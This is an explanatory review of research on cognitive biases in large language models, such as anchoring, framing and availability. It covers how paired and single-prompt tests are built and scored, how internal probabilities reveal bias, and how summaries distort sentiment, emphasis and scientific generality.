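In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) takes up the bounded-rationality arguments and is cautiously optimistic that many of the biases alleged in models will turn out not to be biases. Thorstad also accepts that some are real and undesirable, and calls this attitude "anti-Panglossian", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. A revised version of the paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, counts something as a bias in a model if it would violate a genuine norm of reasoning in a person doing the same task. It then defends models against three accusations of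 bias.

One concerns availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, including "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and reasoned that an unbiased model would choose each category 20% of the time, since it knew nothing about the drugs. After training on 25,296 examples, the model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, so Lin and Ng gave it a bias score of 52 points. But 85.2% of the pairs in the dataset belong to that category. Someone who knew only this should choose it most of the time, and if anything the model relied too little on how common the category was. A version trained on only 100 examples chose it 97.7% of the time, which looks excessive. The 20% is also arbitrary, because merging the other four categories into one would change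 it to 50%. Thorstad's defence is convincing here, and it applies equally to the therapist item, where the answer counted as unbiased also assigns equal probabilities despite the evidence.

Another alleged bias is that code models copy from a misleading function placed above the problem, as Jones and Steinhardt found. Thorstad replies that the function was relevant, because it had the same name as the one the model had to write and in many prompts began with lines from the correct solution. Programmers also rarely try to trick their tools, so a model has good reason to expect the code in a prompt to help. To show a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to prove that the models gave the function too much weight. This defence is weaker, because the prompt still contained a description of the task and examples of correct output, and the copied lines often conflicted with them. Codex's success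 rate also fell sharply, which is at least some evidence that it gave the function too much weight.

People can dispute even a computable answer, as Wason's selection task shows. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. The logical answer is the ace and the seven, since only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people choose this pair, and many choose the ace and the two. Oaksford and Chater (1994) argue that people treat the rule as a claim that aces tend to go with twos. If aces and twos are both rare, finding an ace behind the two is strong evidence of a link, whereas the seven will probably have no ace behind it whether or not there is a link. DeepMind's Chinchilla also tended to turn over the two, so it did badly by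 the logical standard but quite well by Oaksford and Chater's. A tester who wants the logical answer should state that the rule has no exceptions and that the task is to find violations.

Kahneman complained that critics of this kind see only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". The best reply from the heuristics-and-biases side is that incoherent choices lead to losses whatever their origin. Suppose an assistant trades second-hand tablets. It values a tablet at $180 when the other party opens with $300, but at $120 when the other party opens with $60. Someone could repeatedly sell it the tablet for $180 and buy it back for $120. The assistant would lose $60 each time, even if it had learned to trust opening offers from honest markets.

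In Knipper and colleagues' items, using clothing as a cue to someone's job would be reasonable under Gigerenzer's approach, and it is also justified under probability theory, the other side's standard. Taking the sure 100 coins is compatible with expected utility theory and is also a reasonable habit for a player who cannot afford to lose. Neither side has grounds to call these answers biased, so the items are flawed.

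The heuristics-and-biases and bounded-rationality views differ more over anchors. Knipper and colleagues give an example prompt which mentions that 130,000 people, probably mostly tourists, travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in Florida. They regard an answer in the hundreds of thousands as biased, since the population is over 20 million. A bounded-rationality theorist would call that answer biased only if the model gives the right population when asked directly, because otherwise the traffic figure could be a sensible basis for an estimate. The heuristics-and-biases side can rightly reply that the user gets an estimate far too low in either case, but a test with only one anchor cannot show that the anchor influenced the estimate.

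On framing effects, Thorstad agrees with those who say language models are biased. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, an outbreak will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. When the same programmes are described as 400 certain deaths, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die, most prefer the gamble. Thorstad accepts Talboy and Fuller's evidence that models do this too, and considers it undesirable. Their evidence is thin, but it is reasonable to expect the same choice under both wordings, because risk aversion can justify either programme but not switching between them. The only obvious defence of switching is that "200 will be saved" could mean "at least 200", and a tester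 can rule out that reading by writing "exactly 200".

### Ideal reasoners, typical people and users

A tester who scores answers against probability theory assumes that the model ought to reason ideally. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports one definition of an ideal reasoner, by Jiang (2025), with four axioms: it grounds its answers in information, is logically consistent, ignores irrelevant context and can rank its preferences. A cautious agent can meet all four, so an ideal reasoner could still take the 100 coins.

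A researcher who uses a model to stand in for survey respondents wants it to reproduce human biases, such as anchoring. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) therefore classifies each answer by whether it is rational and whether it is human-like. These two goals can also conflict during training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that rewarding models for answers people approve of makes them predict the behaviour that people endorse rather than what people actually do. Such training might improve a model's advice while making it less suitable for simulating the public.

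Users can also ask a model to depart from ideal reasoning. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a model works out from the expected values that it should gamble, but declines because the user wants it to show fear. This would be bad financial advice, but the model did what the user asked.

The table shows how the verdict on the same behaviour depends on the choice.

| Behaviour | Compared with ideal reasoning | Compared with typical people | Compared with the user's wishes |
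|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the person in dress clothes as the therapist | Sound, if clothes and jobs are related | Probably matches | Fine for a guess, wrong if the user asked it to ignore appearance |
| Takes the sure 100 coins | Permissible, depending on wealth and attitude to risk | Matches people who avoid risk | Right for a cautious user |
| Ignores an anchor because it knows the fact | Sound | Differs, since people anchor even with some knowledge | Right for an adviser, wrong for a simulated survey respondent |
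| Switches disease programmes when the wording changes | Biased | Matches | Wrong for an adviser, right for a simulated subject |

For most assistants, a mixture of standards makes sense. The user decides the goals and how much risk to take, and the model should reason well about how to achieve those goals. A shopper who dislikes risk can reasonably want the tablet with the longest guarantee, even if a cheaper one is better value on average. But the user's wishes cannot be the standard for factual claims. If they were, a model could call a slow tablet fast because the shopper hoped it was and still count as unbiased, and no test could detect sycophancy.

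## Testing a model with paired prompts

Paired tests, such as the one with two anchors for the price of a tablet, are the usual way to check whether a model answers consistently. The tester turns each pair of answers into a bias score, which gives the size and direction of the shift between them. The test set by Malberg and colleagues is worth studying in detail because several later studies reused it.

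### From two templates to 30,000 tests

Malberg and colleagues wrote a control template and a treatment template for each bias. In the anchoring test, both templates give the model the role of a manager with some resource to allocate and offer eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control contains the question, "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" The treatment adds a question before this one, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage.

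The templates have gaps for the manager's job, the organisation and the task, which GPT-4o filled in, and for the anchor, which came from a random-number generator. In one published example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must allocate a budget to promote a new service on social media. The anchor is 87, so the treatment includes the question, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" When both templates had the same gap, GPT-4o filled it in one and a program copied the text into the other. Otherwise the control might have been about an advertising budget and the treatment about staff time.

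Tversky and Kahneman compared a high anchor with a low one, but this control has no anchor, so the two prompts also differ in length and number of questions. A tester could avoid this by asking about 87% in one prompt and 13% in the other.

To vary the content, Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o list eight management jobs in each of 25 industries and write a decision for each job, producing the 200 scenarios. They read all 200 and replaced every scenario for the three industries that had implausible ones. Running the resulting 30,000 tests on 20 models cost less than $800.

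Malberg and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's work. They had instructed it not to include any numbers in the anchoring scenarios, because a number there would give the control prompt an anchor too. In an automated check, 98.4% of the anchoring tests met this requirement. The researchers also read 300 tests from the whole set themselves and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

The tested model could reason freely before choosing an option. A second copy of the model, given only the first copy's answer and the list of options, then extracted the choice. Malberg and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Half of the tests listed the options in reverse order, so a preference for the first option would push some answers up and others down.

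Testing some biases requires a different kind of pair. The framing test describes the same result in positive terms in one prompt and negative terms in the other, such as 80% success and 20% failure. The test for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, offers the same two options in both prompts but labels a different one as the current state in each. A biased model picks whichever option has the label.

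The test for information bias, the habit of seeking information that cannot change a decision, is not a proper paired test because one prompt is about the model's confidence in a plan and the other is about whether it needs more information. A sensible manager might be fairly confident in a plan and still want to know more. The test's average score of 0.54, one of the highest in the study, may reflect the difference between the questions more than any bias.

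### Turning two answers into a score

Malberg and colleagues score each pair with the formula

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|).

Here a₁ is the control answer and a₂ is the treatment answer. The formula measures distances from the reference values y₁ and y₂, which are points on the answer scale. The denominator is the larger of the two distances, which keeps the score m between −1 and 1. The factor k is 1 or −1 and accounts for tests whose options run in the opposite direction. A positive score means a bias in the direction observed in people.

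Suppose the marketing manager allocates 30% without the anchor and 60% with it. If we use 90%, the option nearest the anchor, as both reference values and set k to 1, the two answers are 60 and 30 points away from it. The score is (60 − 30) / 60 = 0.5, because the anchor moved the answer halfway from 30% to 90%.

This can give odd results for answers that start near the anchor. If the anchor is 90%, a model that moves from 80% to 90% scores 1 because it has covered the whole distance. A model that moves from 0% to 80% scores only (90 − 10) / 90, or 0.89, even though its answer changed eight times as much.

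Most of the tests use a simpler version without reference values:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂).

Many of these tests use a 7-point scale. An answer that moves from 2 to 4 gets a score of size 2/4 = 0.50, and one that moves from 5 to 7 gets 2/7 = 0.29, although both moved two points. Dividing the shift by the scale's range of 6 gives 0.33 for both.

The table compares the two methods. Its third column shows the results of the simplified formula after reversing the scale, so that 1 becomes 7, 2 becomes 6 and so on.

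| Move | Simplified formula | Same formula, scale renumbered | Shift divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The choice of formula can change which model looks more biased. A model that moves from 2 to 4 scores higher on the simplified formula than one that moves from 4 to 7, but lower when we divide by the range. Renumbering the scale also changes the scores, even if the model chooses the same options. A tester who reverses the options therefore has to convert the answers back to the original numbering before scoring them, because changing the sign of k would not correct its size.

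Dividing by the larger answer makes some sense for percentages, since going from 10% to 20% of a budget doubles the spending, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. It is harder to justify for a 7-point scale of agreement or preference, where 4 does not mean twice as much as 2. Malberg and colleagues treat that scale as an interval scale, meaning that equal steps count as equal differences. On this assumption, a tester can compare differences but not ratios, so dividing by the range is the better choice. A limitation is that if a model's control answer is 6, its answer can rise by only one point.

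Two models' average scores are hard to compare if their control answers differ. Comparing two biases is harder, because the tests use different scales and some anchors or frames are stronger than others. Testers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the answers to both prompts in every pair, so readers can recalculate the scores with another formula.

Huang and colleagues scored the same tests differently, by averaging the change from control to treatment in percentage points. They got −4.3 for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, all models from 2024. Some biases predict a higher answer and others a lower one, so a negative average does not mean that the biases were reversed. The shifts can also cancel out, so a model with several strong biases could still get an average near zero.

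### What the 2024 models scored

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models released between January and September 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. On average, the models scored 0.41 for the framing effect and 0.39 for anchoring.

Anchoring scores varied widely between models. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and GPT-4o 0.60, while WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05. Framing scores varied less, with nearly all between 0.29 and 0.53. Most biases went in the same direction as in people, but the models tended to prefer change to the status quo. They also tended to sell investments that had lost value and keep those that had gained, whereas people often do the opposite.

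Neither a model's size nor its general ability was clearly related to how much bias it showed. These results may not apply to newer models, since Kraishan found a reversed framing effect using items from the same test set.

### Why random answers look biased

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose options at random. Its average score was about zero for every bias, as expected. But its average absolute score, which ignores plus and minus signs, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the 20 language models.

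The random program is as likely to move from 2 to 4 as from 4 to 2. These pairs score 0.50 and −0.50, so they cancel out when averaged, but both count as 0.50 if the signs are removed first. On a 7-point scale, there are 49 equally likely pairs of answers, and their absolute scores under the simplified formula add up to 21, an average of 0.43. The published figure is higher, presumably because some tests use reference values or the 11-point scale, but it must come from removing the sign of each test before averaging. If Malberg and colleagues had averaged the scores for each bias before removing the signs, the random program would have scored about zero.

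An average absolute score therefore mixes bias with inconsistency. A model that has no bias but picks 3, 4 or 5 at random each time would have an average absolute score of 0.19. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but any small difference in wording might still change the model's answer.

A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, failed to choose an option in 33% of tests, yet its average absolute score of 0.32 equalled that of the far more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model that always chose the middle option would score zero on most tests.

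Averaging the signed scores for each bias before removing the signs would fix much of this. But signed averages can hide a real effect if a detail raises the answers in half of the scenarios and lowers them in the other half. Testers should report averages with and without the signs, along with what random answers would score. Repeating each prompt also helps, because it reduces the effect of chance. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and compared the averages.

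### Scoring one prompt at a time

Knipper and colleagues tested more models than Malberg and colleagues but did not pair each prompt with a control. With the help of psychologists, they wrote 220 templates, between 20 and 40 for each of eight biases. In one, a craftsman wants to know the average weight of a tool. A program filled each template 25 times with phrases from lists and numbers from formulas. The researchers wrote each resulting scenario at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. They collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The total is that high because 20 of the models answered the full set at several temperatures.

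The models answered in their own words, so Knipper and colleagues needed a way to identify the choices:

1. A program took each answer option and compared it with every stretch of the response that had the same length. It measured similarity by counting how many characters it would have to change to turn one into the other.
2. It combined the best match, with a weight of 75%, and the average match, with a weight of 25%.
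3. It looked for positive and negative words near the close matches and adjusted the score up or down.
4. It recorded the option with the highest score as the model's choice.

This works without another language model, but it can miss paraphrases. "Both are equally likely" means about the same as the option "It could be either", yet the two share few characters. Malberg and colleagues' extraction method should handle paraphrases better, though it depends on the tested model's ability to interpret its own answer. With either method, having people check a sample is worthwhile.

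A model's result is the share of its choices that count as biased. The lowest average was 17.8%, for OpenAI's o4-mini, and the highest was 57.3%, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. Besides the doubtful standards behind some items, these figures are hard to interpret because random guessing can also produce a high share of biased choices. In one example, the model must say whether people laughing as you enter a room is good, bad or neither, and both "good" and "bad" count as biased. A model guessing at random would be counted as biased two thirds of the time on that item, and half of the time in the example with two surgeons. Qwen2.5-0.5B may therefore have been guessing, so its result is weak evidence of a human-like bias.

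Larger models usually did better, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at both 32 billion and 72 billion. The study's best-known figure for size is unclear, because models above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases" according to the abstract but "by up to 39.5%" according to the conclusion. Size explained about 20% of the variation in interpretation bias (reading a meaning into an ambiguous situation) but only 2% in anchoring. Training also mattered. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained to reason at length before answering, gave biased answers to 18.2% of framing prompts, compared with 39.8% for Qwen2.5-32B.

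More detailed prompts reduced the average biased share from 39.0% to 34.5%. Availability bias improved most, falling from 27.8% at the lowest level of detail to 12.9% at the fourth of the five levels. Overattribution rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level. (The abstract gives this increase as no more than 8.8%, which does not match the paper's table.) Besides background information, prompts at the third and fourth levels often included requests to be objective, accurate or fair, and some of the improvement may come from those requests.

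### Economic decisions

*Behavioral Economics of AI* compares models of different sizes and finds that the effect of size depends on the kind of question. It uses one set of questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and another about beliefs, such as how to update a probability. The study covers twelve models from four companies, the newest from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5.

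Kahneman and Tversky devised one pair of questions about preferences. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and gamble in the second. As in the disease problem, no attitude to risk justifies switching, so the pair is a sound test of consistency.

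Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human error on four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. But their answers to questions about beliefs were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.0 Pro two. With so few questions, a difference of one or two between models means little, but both trends also appeared in longer tasks.

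In one of those tasks, the models saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where xₜ is the current value, xₜ₋₁ is the previous one, μ is a constant and εₜ is a random shock. The number ρ determines how long the effect of a shock lasts. The researchers calculated the ρ implied by each model's forecasts and compared it with the true one. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash expected shocks to last too long, as people do, while the larger models were close to the true value.

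The researchers also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This made the answers somewhat more rational, but adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models still show anchoring. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports it in all ten models tested, including several from 2026. The models worked as agents that could search for information. The shift was 7.6 points for GLM-5, 9.6 for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. The 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from 2.7 to 16.7, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 or GLM-5 anchored less. These numbers cannot be compared with Malberg and colleagues' 0.39 because the tasks and scoring differ.

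The same agents were less prone to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist because of past spending. Opus 5 shifted by 15.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.0, the reverse of their order on anchoring. The researchers separated this shift from the effect of "generic load", which apparently means adding any extra material to the prompt. That effect was zero for both models, so the shift came from the sunk cost itself. A similar control would have strengthened Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, where the treatment prompt is always the longer one.

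Anchors can also affect models that check other people's work. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors in passages, and some prompts understated or overstated the number of errors. On an index of how strongly the stated number affected the model's count, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 when the number was too low and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.07. Gemini 3.1 scored no more than 0.12 in any condition, but it was not necessarily the better checker, since it reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

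### Probabilities and internal evidence

A test that records only the chosen option can miss a bias. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In one framing test, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses, so its choices showed no framing effect. But the probabilities changed strongly with the wording. If the decision had been slightly harder, the wording might have changed the choice too.

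In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured anchoring entirely from probabilities. The questions resembled the one about African countries, with anchors of 10 and 65. For each question, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, then averaged the answers, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "20%" a probability of 0.7 and "30%" a probability of 0.3 after the low anchor, but 0.55 and 0.45 after the high one. Its most likely answer is 20% both times, but the weighted average rises from 23% to 24.5%.

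The median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The models were small and open, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and the human figure comes from a single question, so the comparison does not show that language models anchor less than people.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. The prompt had four parts, and the calculation covered all 16 ways of including or omitting them. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in the logarithm of its probability when the anchor is added. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the estimate, but its average contribution over all answers was often smaller than the low anchor's. This can happen because the estimate depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers. An anchor that doubled the probability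 of every answer would have a large contribution but leave the estimate unchanged. The measure therefore adds little to the evidence about anchoring, and Valencia-Clavijo states that it does not reveal the mechanism inside the model.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* looks for the mechanism behind anchoring. The researchers turned estimation questions into multiple-choice questions whose options include the correct answer and the anchor. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. They measured how strongly the anchor competed with the correct answer, then traced which parts of the network carried this signal to the output. The pathways differed between model families and between models with and without instruction tuning, so a fix that targets one model's pathway may not work on another.

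Huang and colleagues looked for internal signs of several biases, including anchoring. They gave models pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using the models' internal activity. The classifier was right 97.8% of the time, but this alone is weak evidence that it detected the bias, because it may have detected the instruction instead. They then altered the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%, which is better evidence that the direction is related to the biased answers. Llama's general abilities barely declined, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on other benchmarks when the researchers targeted its judgement biases.

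## Measuring distortion in summaries and other free text

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to measure bias in the prose that people read. In an anchoring test, the model only picks one number from a list. To write a summary, it has to decide what to include, how strongly to state each claim and how widely the claim applies, and each decision can introduce bias.

Testing free text also requires a baseline to replace the control prompt of a paired test. For a summary, the tester can use the source document. For text without a source, such as advice or an assessment of a company, the tester can change one detail in the prompt, generate a second text, and compare the two. Most of the difficulty in both methods is in converting prose into numbers.

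### Changes of sentiment

Alessa and colleagues had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. Their first measure checks whether a summary has the same sentiment as its source. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label each text as positive, negative or neutral, then calculated

framing change = summaries whose label differs from their source's / all summaries.

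The published average is 26.42% for the first measure and 10.12% for the second, which concerns emphasis on the opening of the source. According to UC San Diego, the six models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The first four rows of the table come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which covered only those four models and had lower averages, 21.86% and 5.94%. The figures for Qwen and Gemma come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to peer reviewers in September 2025. Averaging all six models over both collections gives exactly the published averages.

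| Model | Sentiment changed, reviews | Sentiment changed, interviews | Closer to opening, reviews | Closer to opening, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
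| Average | 22.4% | 30.5% | 11.8% | 8.5% |

The reviews may be unusual. The July version describes them as a random sample, but the replies to reviewers describe them as the 1,000 longest, with an average of about 2,180 tokens, which is longer than most product reviews.

Most of the changes were also small. The July version breaks them down by direction for its four models, and complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4% of any model's summaries. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Changes from neutral or negative to positive, the kind Alessa and colleagues later used in their purchase experiment, occurred in about 4% of each model's review summaries.

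GPT-3.5-turbo's summary was more positive than the interview in 14.2% of cases and more negative in 10.6%. The score is the sum of these, 24.8%, although they differ by only 3.6 points. A bias has to be systematic, and changes that mostly cancel out could simply mean that the labeller is inconsistent about borderline texts, so an auditor should report the two directions separately.

The labeller's errors could explain much of the score. To choose a labeller, Alessa and colleagues asked three models to guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews. They counted one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive, and GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time. Suppose its sentiment labels are also 92% accurate, its errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either wrong label, and every summary keeps the sentiment of its source. The source and summary would both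 be labelled correctly in 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of cases, and they would share the same wrong label in another 0.3%. The labels would therefore differ in about 15% of cases without any distortion, roughly the rate found for three of the six models on reviews.

That calculation probably overstates the problem, because reviews that are hard to classify tend to have summaries that are hard to classify in the same way. But the 92% may be too high. Guessing a star rating is a different task from labelling the framing of a text, and nobody checked the labeller on interviews. If most of the 500 reviews had four or five stars, a labeller that always answered "positive" would also have done well.

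Even a perfect sentiment labeller would miss a lot, since sentiment is only a small part of framing. A summary of the Samsung tablet review that complained about the speakers but left out the storage would still be negative, and it would mislead a shopper who needs storage. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that most AI summaries of videos omitted the most central event. A sober account of a car accident and one that never mentions the collision might both be neutral in sentiment.

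Some changes of tone are reasonable, though. One of the paper's peer reviewers argued that summarising always involves choices about emphasis, and that the results need a comparison with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the judgement in it, which is convincing for reviews. They also said that what matters for deployment is whether a model's bias is acceptable, because humans could not summarise so much text. But if human summaries of the same texts also changed the label a quarter of the time, few people would call 26.42% evidence of a bias in the models.

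### Emphasis on the opening

Alessa and colleagues' second measure uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction.

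Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the embeddings are (3, 4) for the summary, (4, 3) for the opening third of the source and (12, 5) for the middle third. The summary's similarity to the opening is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to the middle is (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) = 0.86. Alessa and colleagues count a summary as biased towards the opening if the first similarity exceeds the second by more than 0.05, so this one counts. The score is the share of summaries counted as biased in this way.

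They call the 0.05 margin a simple heuristic, and the result depends heavily on it. For Llama-3-8B's review summaries, the average gap between the two similarities was 0.018. The significance test in their replies to reviewers implies that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.020. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 6% would exceed 0.05, close to the reported 7.0%. A margin of 0.03 would raise the share to about 28%, and a margin of 0.07 would lower it to about 1%. The significance test shows that the average gap is not a fluke, but not whether a gap of 0.018 matters in practice.

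The same margin may not suit every model either. Gemma's and Qwen's review summaries were closer to all three parts of the source than the other models' were, possibly just because they were longer or more detailed. Greater length or detail could widen the gaps without any extra emphasis on the opening.

An experiment by Alessa and colleagues casts more doubt on the measure. They had the model summarise each third of a review separately, in about a third of the total length, and joined the results. Unless the model exceeded its length limits, such a summary cannot give the opening much more space than the middle. Yet the share of Llama-3-8B's review summaries that counted as biased rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, so the measure must be sensitive to something besides how much space each part gets. A likely explanation is that people open a review by naming the product and giving a general opinion,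 so the opening resembles almost any summary of the review.

In another experiment, they shuffled the sentences of each review before the model summarised it. This should have lowered the score if the model favoured sentences because they came first, but the score was 11.5%, also higher than without any intervention. It was still the lowest score among the 15 interventions they tried on these summaries, so position may explain part of the effect.

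An opening may also deserve more weight in a summary, because journalists often start an interview by explaining why the guest is in the news. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, so a summary should not favour any of them. The area chair who oversaw the peer review replied that, if this were true, "there would be no point in summarization".

A fairer test would separate importance from position. Before seeing any summaries, readers could mark the ten most important facts in an interview. If six of them are in the opening third, and the summary keeps five of those but only one of the other four, it has kept 83% of the important facts from the opening and 25% of the rest. The opening's larger share of important facts cannot explain that difference. Over many interviews, such a gap would be good evidence of a bias towards openings. This test takes far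 more work than comparing embeddings, though a language model could do some of it if people checked a sample.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research

A more specific method measures one kind of distortion that readers can identify in the text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether models state scientific findings more broadly than the original papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

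Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features in the conclusions of each text:

- Generic claims describe a whole category without saying how many of its members they apply to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- Claims in the present tense suggest that a result holds generally, whereas the past tense ties it to the people in the study.
- Recommendations tell readers what to do, when the paper may only have described what happened.

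They called a text's conclusions "generalised" if it had at least one of these features. Some of the features matter more than others, as two of the researchers' 100 medical abstracts show. One reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. The other said that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated" and changed little else in the claim. Both summaries count as overgeneralised, but only the first could easily mislead a doctor.

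The main score is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus the number of original texts with them. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those 100 abstracts, so its score was 45. This is a net figure, because 48 summaries introduced a generalisation and 3 removed one. The table shows the scores for a plain request and for one that also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

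| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Across all the abstracts, six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the originals. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude.

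Unlike Alessa and colleagues' study, this one also includes a comparison with human summaries. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes summaries of medical research that experts write for other experts, and these did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries (95% interval for the odds ratio 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not the same as "nearly five times more likely", which is how Peters and Chin-Yee describe it. If 20% of human summaries had generalised conclusions, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55%, or 2.7 times as many summaries. That is still a large difference, although press officers and marketing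 departments might generalise more than the experts at *Journal Watch*.

One weakness of the score is that it depends almost entirely on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' results by feature for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. A model that wrote "dulaglutide was safe and effective" would probably not be counted as overgeneralising, while a model that changed every "was" to "is" but kept all the doses and durations would score very badly.

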